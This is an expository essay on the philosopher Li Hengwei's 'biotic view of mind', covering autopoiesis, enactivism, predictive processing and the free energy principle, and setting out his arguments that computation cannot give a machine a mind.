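# Li Hengwei on consciousness, life and the possibility of artificial minds

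## Who is Li Hengwei, and what ideas does he work from?

The Chinese philosopher Li Hengwei (李恒威) argues that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can be intelligent without having a mind, because only living things have minds. Life depends on metabolism, the material exchange by which an organism keeps rebuilding itself, and he holds that no computation can produce metabolism.

In *Posthuman Views of Mind in Life*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024) report the case Li Hengwei makes in a 2023 book, whose title they translate as *The Biotic View of Mind and Issues of Posthuman Society*. Li's central thesis, which he calls the "biotic view of mind", is that understanding mind has to start from the continuity, well-being, adaptation and evolution of life.

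### Posts, books and papers

Li is a professor at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. The author note in Li and Wang (2020), *Post-human Social Landscapes and Artificial Intelligence*, lists him in the university's philosophy department and its Center for the Study of Language and Cognition. His more recent papers list him in the School of Philosophy. They include Li and Ruan (2024), *Consciousness Study as the Next Threshold of Artificial Intelligence*, and Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), *Brain, Cognition and Society*, a written conversation between Li and five Zhejiang colleagues, most of them from economics, computing, brain science and medicine.

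The state funds much of this work, from both its humanities and science budgets. Li and Wang credit a major National Social Science Fund project on personal identity. Li and Ruan credit two grants from the same fund and one from a Ministry of Science and Technology brain-research programme. Each paper lists its authors' grants together, so the lists don't show which projects Li leads.

China Social Sciences Press published the earliest of Li's books listed on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, in 2007, with support from a provincial planning project. Its title means roughly *The Complexity of the "Life-World" and Its Cognitive-Dynamic Model*. "Life-world" is a term from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it, for the everyday world people inhabit before any science describes it.

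In the same year, Li and three co-authors published an English paper, *Representation and Development of Cognition*. It addresses a dispute between symbolism, which holds that thinking consists of operations on inner symbols, and dynamical systems theory, which models thinking as continuous change in a system over time. Much of the dispute is over representations, inner states that stand for things outside. Li and his co-authors divided cognitive development into three levels, from sensing and movement to mental imagery to language. They concluded that representation is necessary but not sufficient for cognition. They also declined to endorse "strong coupling", roughly the idea that an organism and its surroundings are so tightly bound together that representations are unnecessary.

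Li seems to have kept this moderate position. Going by Liu and colleagues' review, the 2023 book still allows for representations, treating them as instruments valued for the action they make possible.

Li's other English papers include one written with Xu Cihua in 2011 on what metaphor has in common with abduction, the kind of reasoning that goes from a puzzling fact to a likely explanation. In 2012 he and Li Hengxi wrote about the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order volition, a person's wish that a particular desire be the one that moves them to act. They argued that when someone's desires conflict, the real conflict is between second-order volitions. In 2017 he and Dong Da reviewed a book by the psychiatrist and philosopher Georg Northoff on what we can learn about healthy brains from unwell ones, and in 2025 he and Jing Zhang published a short piece on consciousness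 from an evolutionary perspective. PhilPeople also credits him with a paper on imaging single protein molecules by electron tomography, which appears to be by someone else with the same name.

The 2023 book, also from China Social Sciences Press, brings together the main ideas in an introduction and nine chapters. The first four chapters set out the biotic view. The next four cover AI, cyborgs (hybrids of organism and machine) and the forms a "posthuman" society might take. The last chapter is about the split between the sciences and the humanities.

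Li writes mainly in Chinese, and few of his Chinese texts are openly available in full. His articles are mostly available as abstracts. The main open account of the 2023 book is an eight-page review in English by Liu and colleagues, which quotes him three times and paraphrases the rest. The review is warm and raises no objections. One of its corresponding authors, Da Dong, has the same name as Li's 2017 co-author, so it may well be a colleague's reading. According to the review, the book divides posthuman society into an "Industry 4.0" society, a cyborg society and a society of the technological singularity (a supposed future point at which AI surpasses human intelligence in every domain and escapes human control). Li and Wang's 2020 abstract lists the same three, which provides an independent check on this point.

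The Chinese and English abstracts also don't always match. Li and Ruan call on builders of conscious AI to distinguish consciousness from intelligence. The English abstract warns that otherwise "inanimate silicon-based machines will never be able to mimic our consciousness". The Chinese version warns only of continuing confusion over whether AI is conscious and whether it threatens human survival. Neither PhilPeople nor the journals' author notes mention Li's education.

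### The computer picture of the mind and the enactivist reply

Li's work belongs to a long reaction against the idea that the mind is a kind of computer. In that older view, the senses turn stimulation into inner symbols, rules rearrange the symbols according to their form, and the result drives the muscles. For example, when a person sees rain, a symbol for rain enters the system, a rule connects rain with umbrellas, and the person reaches for an umbrella.

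In this account, it does not matter whether the symbols are made of neurons, transistors or anything else. The account therefore fits with functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, so any material organised in the right way could have it. If both are correct, making an artificial mind requires only finding the right program.

The philosopher Evan Thompson writes in his 2018 review of *Evolving Enactivism* that the computational view "downplays the importance of the physical body". Proponents of embodied cognitive science oppose the computational view and hold that cognition depends on the body both causally and constitutively. The causal claim is that what happens in the body beyond the brain makes a real difference to thinking. The constitutive claim is that the body is a proper part of thinking. If a child adds four and three on her fingers, her fingers help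 her brain reach seven according to the causal claim, and moving them is part of the adding according to the constitutive claim.

Defenders of the computer picture can accept the causal claim and attach cameras and motors to the machine. The constitutive claim is harder to reconcile with their view, but it is also harder to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* points out that examples of the body influencing thought don't by themselves show that functionalism is mistaken, and that anyone who wants that conclusion needs further philosophical argument. Li needs such an argument too.

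The version of the embodied reply that matters most to him comes from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. They called their approach "enaction", and it grew into enactivism, the view that cognition arises in a living body's activity in its environment and is not the processing of inner symbols. Varela, Thompson and Rosch argue that a creature brings forth the world it deals with by acting in it, and that creature and world depend on each other. They reject the computer picture, in which the mind's job is to form a correct inner copy of a ready-made world outside it. Sugar, for instance, is a molecule whatever lives nearby, but it is *food* only where an organism can use it. Its significance comes from the way the organism lives, though the sugar still has to be there.

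The book also tied cognitive science to phenomenology and Buddhist practice, on the grounds that a science of mind has to deal with experience from the inside. Thompson (2017), in *Enaction Without Hagiography*, describes the motive as a search for a "non-dual" way of thinking that doesn't begin by splitting mind from world but could still generate new scientific research. He was responding to two sympathetic commentators, whom he criticized for writing about enaction too reverently and neglecting its history and recent developments.

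Li translated this book into Chinese with Li Hengxi, Wang Qiu and others, and Zhejiang University Press published the translation in 2010 as 《具身心智：认知科学和人类经验》. In the title, 具身 translates "embodied" and means something like "having a body", while 心智 means "mind". Zhang (2015) also uses 具身 in the term for "embodied cognition", 具身认知, in *认知科学革命中的针尖对麦芒*, a book review for a general science magazine. Zhang, then a doctoral student in Zhejiang's philosophy department, reports that the early blind enthusiasm for embodied cognition had worn off and that neither side seemed able to defeat the other outright.

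Some of the Chinese words bear directly on Li's argument. He writes 意识 for consciousness and 智能 for intelligence, and artificial intelligence is 人工智能. The character 智, which suggests cleverness or wisdom, occurs both in the word for mind and in the word for intelligence. A Chinese reader thus meets a verbal link between two things that Li wants to keep apart, a link that English doesn't have. (His terms for the posthuman debates are more straightforward: 后人类 is "posthuman", 技术奇点 is "technological singularity", and 赛博格 simply imitates the sound of "cyborg".)

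Li also continues the attempt to join science to lived experience. The last chapter of the 2023 book starts from C. P. Snow's complaint that "two cultures", scientific and literary, have stopped understanding each other. Li uses biology to represent the scientific culture and phenomenology to represent the literary one. According to Liu and colleagues, he then describes three routes to a "third culture": writing popular science; combining knowledge from neuroscience, psychology and evolutionary biology; and extending neuroscience into other fields. The reviewers add that the first may only deepen the gap. In their account, all three routes start from the sciences, which leaves phenomenology's contribution rather unclear. They themselves suggest that the biotic view could connect the two cultures, since a living thing is both an object for biology and a subject with a point of view.

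### Autopoiesis: a cell and a thermostat

If mind belongs to living things, a good deal hangs on what counts as living. Li draws here on the philosopher Hans Jonas's analysis of metabolism, on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's "archaeology of mind", and above all on the theory of autopoiesis, which Varela developed with Humberto Maturana. The word means self-production. An autopoietic system is one whose internal reactions make the boundary and the components that keep those reactions going. Liu and colleagues explain Li's view with three criteria that they take from Thompson's 2007 book *Mind in Life*:

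- The system has a semipermeable boundary, one that lets some things through and keeps others out.
- A network of reactions inside the boundary produces that boundary.
- The same network includes reactions that regenerate the system's components.

A bacterium meets all three. Its membrane is a thin double layer of fatty molecules that admits some substances and blocks others. Enzymes in the cell make those molecules from material that comes in through the membrane. The enzymes also wear out, and other reactions in the cell build new ones. Only the cell's reactions replace the membrane as it decays, and without the membrane they would stop because the chemicals would drift apart.

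A thermostat can look a little like this because it also keeps something steady. It registers a room's temperature, compares it with a setting, and turns the heating on or off. But its casing came from a factory, and the thermostat can't make or repair it. When the sensor corrodes, somebody has to replace it. Even if the air vents counted as a semipermeable boundary, the thermostat would fail the other two criteria. It keeps the room at a temperature the householder picked, whereas the bacterium maintains itself.

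The comparison shows that self-regulation alone is too weak a test for life, since engineers have built self-regulating devices for centuries. The thermostat fails because of what it doesn't do, not because it is made of metal and plastic. None of the criteria requires carbon or water, so a machine that built and rebuilt itself out of materials around it would seem to pass. Biology has awkward cases too, such as a dormant bacterial spore, which has hardly any reactions running but which few people would call dead. Liu and colleagues treat autopoiesis as a contribution to an unfinished search for a definition of life.

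The criteria also don't mention mind. They describe a chemical organisation, and someone could accept them all and still think that a bacterium has no more of a mind than a thermostat does. Getting from life to mind takes a further claim. In *Mind in Life*, Thompson claims that where there is life there is mind, because the two share principles of self-organisation. He wanted to address the "explanatory gap", the difficulty of seeing how anything in nature could give rise to experience. The philosopher Charles Siewert, reviewing the book, points out that Thompson doesn't claim to close the gap completely, only to enrich the resources for addressing it. Li's biotic view makes the same move from life to mind, and Liu and colleagues class it among the strong versions of the claim.

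## Why does he hold that mind is grounded in life?

Li connects life to mind through value. On the biotic view, as Liu and colleagues describe it, a living thing regulates and maintains itself through metabolism. It keeps its acidity, salts and fuel stores within the limits its chemistry can tolerate, which biologists call homeostasis. Everything the organism does ultimately serves to maintain this balance, which is therefore its "highest biological value". That value gives the organism a purpose of its own, which no designer or owner assigned to it. Liu and colleagues call this "intrinsic teleonomy". Teleonomy is a biologist's word for goal-directedness that nobody intended.

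Many bacteria swim towards sugar. A chemist can describe the whole process in terms of receptors, signalling proteins and a rotating tail. According to the biotic view, that description omits the fact that sugar is good for the bacterium, which will fall apart without fuel. The standard of good and bad comes from the bacterium's own organisation.

Li also argues from evolution. An organism that could respond to only a few kinds of stimulus could live in only a few places. Organisms evolved loops between sensing and moving, which let them respond to more kinds of stimulus and live in more places. Perception, emotion and thought are part of the same evolutionary history and still serve the same purpose.

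Liu and colleagues present the steps about value while arguing for the biotic view themselves, and they cite no page of Li's book for those steps. The wording is therefore theirs, and some of the reasoning may be too.

The step from balance to purpose is the most open to dispute. Every reaction in a cell could help keep the cell going without it being true in any sense that the cell *ought* to keep going. Huffermann compares the original theory of autopoiesis with the later enactive approach and concludes that they differ on how to fit purpose into nature. In his reading, the enactive approach holds that even minimal life requires "sense-making", or responding to things according to what they mean for one's own survival. Li therefore can't derive purposes from autopoiesis alone.

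Jonas offers one way to supply them. *Life-mind continuity* (Oest, 2024) lists "needful freedom" among the features Jonas found in even the simplest cells. A cell is free of any particular matter because it remains the same cell while replacing its molecules, but it needs a constant supply of new matter to do so. A stone needs nothing to remain a stone. This contrast makes it natural to speak of a cell's needs, though a critic could reply that "need" here means only that the cell will stop existing if the supply stops.

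### Prediction in the service of action

Li finds support in pragmatism, the philosophical tradition that judges ideas by the difference they make in practice. He treats sensing and acting as a single loop, whereas the view of the mind as a computer puts action last. An organism must act on its surroundings as well as represent them, since an accurate representation of food doesn't feed it, and its representations matter because of what it can do with them.

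His account of how the loop works comes from predictive processing, an influential theory in cognitive science. An organism draws on earlier encounters to build a model of what is around it, how to respond and what sensations the response will bring. It uses the model to predict what comes next. Its dealings with the environment go smoothly if the prediction fits, and a mismatch is called a "prediction error". In a sentence that Liu and colleagues quote directly, Li says the organism can then either act to change its situation or revise its model.

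Suppose a woman wakes up thirsty in the dark. She reaches for the glass on her bedside table, expecting to touch it, but her hand finds nothing there. She can act by feeling along the table until she finds the glass, or she can revise her model because she now remembers leaving the glass in the kitchen. The revision leads her to walk to the kitchen, an action that involves its own predictions about doors and light switches.

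Her thirst also signals a mismatch between the water her body has and the water it needs, but here only one of the remedies works. If her brain came to expect dehydration, the error would disappear and she would die. This is why a theory about prediction might belong in a theory about life. According to Liu and colleagues, Li holds that the entire predictive system exists to help a living thing survive, flourish and adapt through action.

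### Three claims about life and mind

In 1994 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguished several claims about the continuity of life and mind, and Liu and colleagues use his labels. The weak thesis is that anything with a mind is alive. The strong thesis, in their wording, is that life is both necessary and sufficient for mind. The methodological thesis is that to understand a mind, one has to understand its role in the whole living system.

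Godfrey-Smith's own strong thesis, which Oest quotes, doesn't mention necessary or sufficient conditions. It holds that life and mind share an abstract pattern of organisation, and that the pattern is richer in the case of mind. Oest points out that a system could share much of this pattern without being alive. Godfrey-Smith later explained that he had meant a version that also implies the weak thesis, but his original wording leaves the matter open. The definitions have quite different consequences for particular cases:

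| Claim | Bacterium | Plant | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | May have no mind | May have no mind | Has no mind unless it is alive |
| Strong, in Liu and colleagues' wording | Has a mind | Has a mind | Has a mind only if it is alive |
| Strong, in Godfrey-Smith's original wording | Has the basic pattern, perhaps without a mind | Has the basic pattern, perhaps without a mind | Might have a mind if it shared enough of the pattern |
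| Methodological | Any mind it has requires study as part of its life | Any mind it has requires study as part of its life | Nothing follows about whether it has a mind |

Liu and colleagues class Li's view as strong. But the definition they report from the first page of his book, that understanding mind has to start from life, sounds more like the methodological thesis. In the three sentences they quote, Li doesn't claim that life is sufficient for mind, or even that it is necessary. The best evidence that he thinks it necessary is that his argument against the technological singularity relies on machines having no metabolism.

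Li's argument about machines depends only on the claim that life is necessary for mind. If only living things have minds, a lifeless robot has no mind, whether or not bacteria have one. Li also claims that life is sufficient for mind, which implies that bacteria and plants have minds, but he could drop this claim without weakening his argument about machines.

He needs more than the observation that every known mind belongs to a living thing. Oest notes that life and mind could always occur together for reasons other than a shared nature. Perhaps evolution is the only process that has produced minds so far. The pattern would then be a historical fact and would not rule out a mind with a different origin.

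### Is self-production enough for a mind?

Maturana and Varela held that cognition, at least, is grounded in life. In a passage Oest quotes, they wrote that "living as a process is a process of cognition". An organism stays alive by interacting with its environment in ways that suit its organisation, and they counted this interaction as knowing the environment.

*Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* defends a more cautious claim, that self-production gives a cell intentionality, the philosophers' term for being directed at something. On this view, a single cell that maintains itself already has a basic directedness guided by its biological needs, but mental representation needs a separate explanation. The paper also leaves room for artificial agents with intentionality, so this account of the cell doesn't by itself restrict mind to life.

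Even enactivists disagree about how much of a mind a cell has. Thompson's *Mind in Life* treats sense-making as a minimal form of cognition. Oest reports that the enactivists Tom Froese and Ezequiel Di Paolo reply that cognition requires a nervous system, which excludes bacteria and plants. De Jesus's *Autopoietic enactivism, phenomenology and the deep continuity between life and mind* discusses a similar complaint from Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who think enactivists like Thompson count too much as cognition.

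There has been criticism in China too. *Whether Life Understanding is Helpful for Mind Understanding* (*Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, 2021) argues that autopoiesis is too complex to be the basic property that life and cognition share. It also questions how enactivists extend the logic of autopoiesis to cognition. The criticism would apply to Li if he holds that self-production suffices for mind.

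Some of the dispute is about words. Kirchhoff (2018), in *Autopoiesis, free energy, and the life-mind continuity thesis*, observes that there is no consensus on what counts as life or what defines mind. Self-production may well be enough to make some things good or bad for an organism. But two people might agree about everything a bacterium does and still disagree about whether that counts as having a mind.

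But two substantial questions remain, one of them about feeling. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, Thompson (2022) considers whether biopsychism, the position that all living things feel, follows from the enactive idea that life creates values and acts on them. He thinks there is a plausible case but concedes a gap between responding differently to good and bad things and experiencing them as pleasant or unpleasant. Li's steps from balance to purpose leave the same gap. They explain why sugar is good for a bacterium, but not whether anything feels good to it.

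The other question is about representation. A bacterium can swim towards sugar, but a person can also believe, wrongly, that there is sugar in the tin. In *Examining the Continuity between Life and Mind*, Wiese and Friston (2021) call a mind "basic" if it is directed at its surroundings without representing them, and they ask how basic minds are related to minds that do represent. They use "weak" and "strong" differently from Godfrey-Smith. Their weak thesis is that every living system has a basic mind. Their strong thesis is that the concepts that explain basic minds are also central to understanding minds that represent.

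They approach the question through the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. The idea is that a system keeps its form in a changing world by avoiding sensory states that would be improbable for a system of its kind. The "surprise" of a sensory state *s* is −ln *p*(*s*). A state with a probability of one half has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise of about 4.6. A system usually can't calculate this directly, but it can reduce a related quantity, free energy:

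*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*[*q*(*x*), *p*(*x* | *s*)]

Here *x* stands for the hidden causes of the sensory state, and *q*(*x*) is the system's current estimate of them. *D* measures how far that estimate is from the best one available given *s*. Since *D* is never negative, free energy is never lower than surprise. Improving the estimate reduces *D*, and acting can change *s*. These two processes correspond roughly to Li's two remedies for a prediction error.

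A scientist can match a bacterium's internal chemistry to an estimate, *q*(*x*), and predict its behaviour, but this doesn't show that the chemistry is about anything. Wiese and Friston therefore say that all living systems can be described *as if* they had representational states. They argue that this "as-if representationality" helps to explain both kinds of mind, and that genuine representation can develop from it.

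In a footnote to this proposal, Wiese and Friston suggested that the conditions an organism needs for survival also act as truth conditions. One of the paper's referees doubted this and, in a report the journal published, asked them to answer the objection that biological norms have nothing to do with norms of content. The objection has force, because a false belief can keep someone alive. For example, a walker who mistakes a harmless snake for a viper may back away and stay safe.

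The same referee also cited Korbak's argument from the opposite direction. Hutto and Myin grant that language has content, and Korbak argues that signalling inside cells meets their description of language. If so, there are no basic minds without content, and the gap disappears because representation was there from the start.

I think the best enactivist reply accepts the gap but denies that it breaks continuity. Myin and van den Herik, as Oest reports them, hold that human thought with content is new in kind but developed gradually, through practices of telling the truth, from skills that people share with other animals. For example, a child can learn to answer "Is there sugar in the tin?" by first learning to look, point and fetch. Each step can be explained, even if bacteria have nothing like the finished ability.

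This reply weakens Li's argument, because if shared practices produce thought with content, self-production explains only the kind of creature that takes part in them. He would then need a further reason why the participants must be alive. He may also prefer Wiese and Friston's approach, since he keeps representations as tools for action and they try to explain how representations arise.

### Does prediction tie mind to life?

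Machines can also make predictions, compare them with what happens and correct their models. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text and adjusting its internal settings when it does badly. A robot can reach for a cup, miss and try again. Neither has a metabolism, so prediction can't be what sets living things apart.

Li's distinction between intelligence and mind makes the problem worse. Liu and colleagues describe predictive processing as an account of how humans, or "higher organisms" in general, solve problems and adapt. They call this ability intelligence, which Li grants to machines that have no minds, so on his view the theory explains something that machines can share. The theory also doesn't support the idea that bacteria have minds, since it concerns higher organisms.

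The free energy principle looks more promising because it begins with how a system stays in existence. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* argues for combining it with enactivism. Friston defines living systems by how they maintain their states and form, which suggests a close relation to autopoiesis. Bogotá, in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, explores whether the two approaches can be integrated and reports that critics object to the match.

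The principle may also cover too much. *A Tale of Two Principles* recounts that some researchers present it as a theory of every "thing", living or not. Wiese and Friston's draft distinguished organisms from other systems that hold a steady state partly by saying that some of those systems "dissipate rapidly". The referee who raised the problem about truth replied that some candles burn for days and some mayflies live for only 24 hours. A flame also returns to the same states and maintains the processes that keep it burning.

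Autopoiesis gives Li a better answer to the candle than the principle does. A flame fails the test for autopoiesis because it doesn't build a semipermeable boundary or regenerate the parts of a network inside one. This answer relies entirely on self-production, though, not on prediction.

Li could still say that predictions matter to an organism in a way they don't matter to a machine. The thirsty woman will die if she keeps being wrong about where to find water, whereas a robot with a flat battery can sit in a cupboard for a year and start again when somebody charges it. This difference is real and follows from metabolism, but it supports Li's conclusion only with the further premise that a mind must have something to lose.

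Other people who link life and mind don't draw his conclusion. Oest notes that Wiese and Friston deny that their strong thesis makes life necessary for mind and argue that it is compatible with realism about computation, the view that some systems really compute. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* goes further by treating living itself as a kind of computation, in which each organism "computes its own survival". It also draws on the free energy principle and defends a continuum of cognition across all life. Li can accept much of that picture of life, but to rule out machine minds he has to show that metabolism involves something no computation can supply.

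## What does he say consciousness and the self are?

Li's clearest available statement about consciousness opens *Unveiling the mysterious veil of consciousness*, a five-page piece from 2025 written with Jing Zhang. In the extract on PhilPeople, they call consciousness "the most familiar and unquestionable reality that humans experience every day", but say it also seems to be the strangest "thing" on the planet because of what is involved in understanding it. Presumably they mean that nobody can study consciousness from outside, because anyone who studies it uses their own consciousness to do so.

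If Li and Zhang mean "unquestionable" strictly, they reject illusionism from the start. Illusionists such as the philosopher Keith Frankish hold that experience, as philosophers usually describe it, is an illusion the brain produces, and they try to explain why people are so sure that pain has a private, inner feel without accepting that it has one. But Li and Zhang may only mean that nobody seriously doubts being awake and seeing things, which an illusionist can accept.

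The subtitle, "an evolutionary perspective", fits the biotic view. Evolutionary accounts of consciousness usually try to explain what it does for an animal. Pain, for instance, makes a burned animal guard the wound and avoid fire in future. But natural selection acts on this behavior, so such an account also has to show that the feeling of pain helps cause the behavior and doesn't just accompany it.

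### The organism, the felt self and the person

The word "self" can mean several things here. A cell has a self only in the sense that it produces and maintains itself as one unit. A woman with a headache also has a felt self, because she experiences the pain as hers without having to think about who she is. She has another self made of memories and plans. She grew up in Hangzhou, works as a nurse and means to retire at sixty. She could lose most of these memories and plans to severe amnesia and still feel the headache as hers.

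Li's available work covers the cell and the person much better than the felt self. His views on persons appear in the 2012 paper with Li Hengxi, which starts from Frankfurt's theory that second-order volition is essential to being a person. Frankfurt's best-known example is a drug addict who craves the drug but wants to act on his desire to stay clean. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who has desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

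Li and Li hold that the real conflict is between second-order volitions. This fits a doctor who wants to be moved by duty to stay at the hospital and also by love to go home to her sick daughter. She endorses both motives and can't act on both. The unwilling addict is a harder case because he seems torn but has only one second-order volition, which is to be moved by his desire to stay clean. Li and Li could answer that he is fighting a craving he doesn't accept as his own, which is close to how Frankfurt describes him. What belongs to the self would then depend partly on what a person endorses.

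This idea of a person is demanding enough to exclude a newborn baby, which has no wishes about which of its wishes to act on but can presumably feel pain. So the 2012 paper can't also serve as an account of consciousness, and nothing in its abstract suggests that Li intended it as one.

An account of the felt self depends heavily on whether awareness always includes awareness of itself. Many phenomenologists, from Edmund Husserl to Dan Zahavi, think it does. They argue that someone who sees a red cup is aware of both the cup and seeing it, without any second act of attention. One argument for this view is that the alternative leads to an infinite regress. If she needed a separate conscious state to be aware of the seeing, she would need another to be aware of that state, and so on.

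The philosopher David Rosenthal avoids the regress differently. In his theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a further thought about being in it, but the further thought can be unconscious, so the series stops there. The theory makes it hard to explain how babies and animals could be conscious, since they may not be capable of such thoughts.

Neither Li's English abstracts nor Liu and colleagues' review says which side he takes. Husserl's side fits his use of phenomenology better, but that is only an inference.

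Li helped translate *The Embodied Mind*, which contains a Buddhist argument about the self. According to this argument, someone who examines her experience closely finds bodily processes, feelings, perceptions, habits and moments of consciousness, all of them temporary, but no lasting self that owns them. A moment of awareness could still be aware of itself, since that requires no permanent owner. Luo and colleagues list the translation in the notes to their 2026 conversation. Li must know the argument well, but he may not agree with it. The abstracts on PhilPeople don't mention Buddhist or Chinese philosophy, so it is unclear whether he draws on either.

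Panksepp, whose "archaeology of mind" Li uses in his account of life, is a better-documented source. He argued that the oldest form of consciousness is raw emotional feeling, which comes from brain regions beneath the cortex that all mammals share. When researchers stimulate these regions electrically, animals show rage, fear or eager searching, and they will work to turn some kinds of stimulation on and others off. Young rats whose cortex has been removed still play. Panksepp concluded that a core self exists in these regions before memory and language add anything to it.

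If Li accepts that conclusion, he can explain the felt self in a way that fits his emphasis on bodily regulation. An animal would experience the state of its own life as hunger, fear and pain, and the self based on memory would develop later. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux objects that these circuits control emotional behaviour and that conscious feeling needs further processing in the cortex. Even if Panksepp is right, his evidence comes from animals with brains, so it gives Li no reason to think that a bacterium or a plant feels anything.

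### First-person description and brain science

In a table, Liu and colleagues contrast the "two cultures" that Li wants to bring together. The scientific culture studies public, physical things through third-person observation and experiment, and it produces knowledge of objects. The humanistic culture studies a subject's inner life through first-person immersion and reflection, and it produces an understanding of the subject's existence.

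Consciousness is hard for either culture to study alone. A brain scan of a patient in pain shows which areas are active, but researchers know the activity is related to pain only because patients have told them when it hurts. The patient can describe the pain as burning or throbbing but can't tell from the feeling which nerves are involved.

Varela called his method for combining the two "neurophenomenology". In an experiment published in 2002, Antoine Lutz, Varela and their colleagues asked people to look at a pattern of dots until they saw a three-dimensional shape in it. The participants had practised describing their state of mind just before the shape appeared, for example whether they had felt steadily ready or distracted. The researchers grouped the trials by these descriptions and found that patterns of brain activity differed between the groups. Without the descriptions, they would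 probably have averaged those differences away as noise.

The experiment is a good argument for using both kinds of evidence, but it doesn't explain why any brain activity comes with experience. Liu and colleagues go further and write that the biotic view enables a "seamless transition" between phenomenology and science. Living things give the two disciplines a common subject, but a biologist's complete account of an organism might still leave out what its life feels like.

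Combining methods in this way is much older than neurophenomenology. The American pragmatist William James (1842–1910) thought that psychologists had to study the brain because it is the direct physical condition of mental life. He also relied on careful description of his own experience. He treated religious experience as part of the normal range of consciousness and looked for its connections with the nervous system. Liu and colleagues link Li to pragmatism without mentioning James. They say Li draws on its view of knowledge as a tool for action, so it would be a mistake to attribute James's whole theory of experience to Li.

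Li has shown an interest in how brains depend on their surroundings. In a 2017 review, he and Dong Da praised Northoff's "careful and alluring" investigation of the brain and its environment. Luo, Li and four colleagues call the brain a "social organ". They describe its workings as a spectrum from psychopathy to creativity, and say that brain scientists and social scientists should study interventions in it together. The abstract doesn't show which of the six contributed this social view of the brain.

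### If all matter had experience, why would life be the threshold?

Panpsychists hold that some form of experience is a basic feature of the physical world. They think an electron, for example, has some extremely simple experience, and that human consciousness is built from such experiences. They don't usually mean that stones have thoughts. The view is attractive because it doesn't require experience to arise from matter that had none.

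Li's position on panpsychism does not appear in his English abstracts or in the review of his book. Liu and colleagues say the biotic view gets beyond souls and "substance dualism", the belief that mind and body are two different kinds of thing. A panpsychist could agree, but so could a physicalist, who thinks everything is physical, or a neutral monist, who thinks mind and matter both come from something that is neither.

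James's "radical empiricism" is close to neutral monism. He proposed that the world consists of "pure experience", which counts as mental or physical depending on what it is connected with. The room a reader is sitting in is part of her life story, along with her moods and memories, and also part of the history of the house, along with the builders and the plumbing. James thought the same room belonged to both histories, so there was no gap between an inner copy and an outer thing. Someone with Li's views could add that the first kind of history requires a living body. But Li would have to argue for that, and his theory of representations doesn't commit him to it.

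According to Liu and colleagues, the biotic view makes mind "fundamentally a phenomenon of life or organic beings". If "mind" there includes every kind of experience, Li can't be a panpsychist, because an electron isn't alive. He must then explain how experience began when chemicals without experience became organised into a cell, which is the problem panpsychists hoped to avoid.

He could instead separate experience from mind. All matter might have some trace of experience, while only an organism has a mind, because only an organism is a single subject for which things go well or badly. Life could then also help explain how tiny experiences combine into one big one, which panpsychists have trouble explaining. James raised this difficulty in 1890, pointing out that if twelve men each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence, however closely the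 men stand together. A living cell is at least more unified than a row of men, because its parts continually produce one another.

But the human body contains trillions of living cells, and each of them maintains itself. If self-production is what makes a subject, a person would seem to be trillions of subjects, and it is unclear why there should also be a single subject who feels a headache. The obvious answer, which I think is plausible, is that the nervous system connects the body's activities into a single point of view. But on that answer, the nervous system makes the subject, rather than life as such. Anyone who denies that machines can have minds would then need to explain why only living tissue could make the right kind of connections.

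The biotic view is therefore easier to defend if Li rejects panpsychism. He would still have to explain how experience began, but he could say that a computer chip has no experience at all. A panpsychist can't say that, because she thinks the matter in the chip has some experience. She can only deny that the chip's experiences add up to a mind.

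## Could an AI system have a mind, on his view?

Li holds that running a program is not enough to give a machine a mind. According to Liu and colleagues, his 2023 book makes two arguments against the technological singularity: that mind is distinct from intelligence, and that computation cannot produce a metabolism. The reviewers summarize both arguments in a single sentence and leave out most of the steps.

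The argument about intelligence probably goes like this:

1. Progress in AI makes machines more intelligent.
2. Having intelligence is not the same as having a mind.
3. A machine could become an independent being with purposes of its own only if it had a mind.
4. So progress in intelligence doesn't by itself turn a machine into an independent being.

Someone might reply that computation could produce a mind in some other way. The argument about metabolism is meant to rule that out:

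1. Only living things have minds.
2. Only things with a metabolism are alive.
3. Computation can't produce a metabolism.
4. So computation can't produce a mind.

Both conclusions follow from their premises, but neither rules out a mindless machine that surpasses human intelligence in every domain. Li's arguments count only against the further idea that such a machine would be a rival with a life of its own.

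The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, similarly distinguishes intelligence, which is mainly about doing things, from consciousness, which is mainly about being. People assume the two go together because they do in humans. Seth points out that, as far as he knows, nobody has called AlphaFold conscious, though it works rather like a language model. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes and doesn't talk, so the example makes it plausible that people attribute consciousness to language models because they talk. It doesn't show that intelligence and consciousness are separate in any given machine, and Li needs the metabolism argument for that.

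### Simulating a metabolism and having one

Suppose a programmer writes a detailed model of a bacterium, with numbers for its sugar, its enzymes and the state of its membrane. When the sugar number reaches zero, the model bacterium dies, but the computer keeps running because it is powered by electricity, not sugar. Seth makes the same point with a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't make anything wet.

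He also allows an exception for things that are themselves computations, since simulating one produces the real thing. A simulated pocket calculator, for instance, really adds. So even if Li is right that no program metabolises, that shows nothing about minds unless a mind is more like digestion than addition. To establish that, he needs the premise that only living things have minds, which his opponents reject.

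Li's claim about metabolism is at least stronger than some other arguments about the limits of machines. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that artificial general intelligence will fail because nobody can perfectly model the human brain and nervous system. Rapaport (2023) replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they show only that it is impossible in practice with current mathematics. Better mathematics wouldn't affect Li's claim, because even a perfect model of a cell burning sugar wouldn't burn any sugar.

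But the claim covers only computation, and artificial systems can be made in other ways. If chemists assembled a cell from lifeless ingredients, and it then built and repaired its own membrane, it would be both artificial and alive. Li's premises don't rule out such a cell having a mind, and if he also holds that life is sufficient for mind, it would have one.

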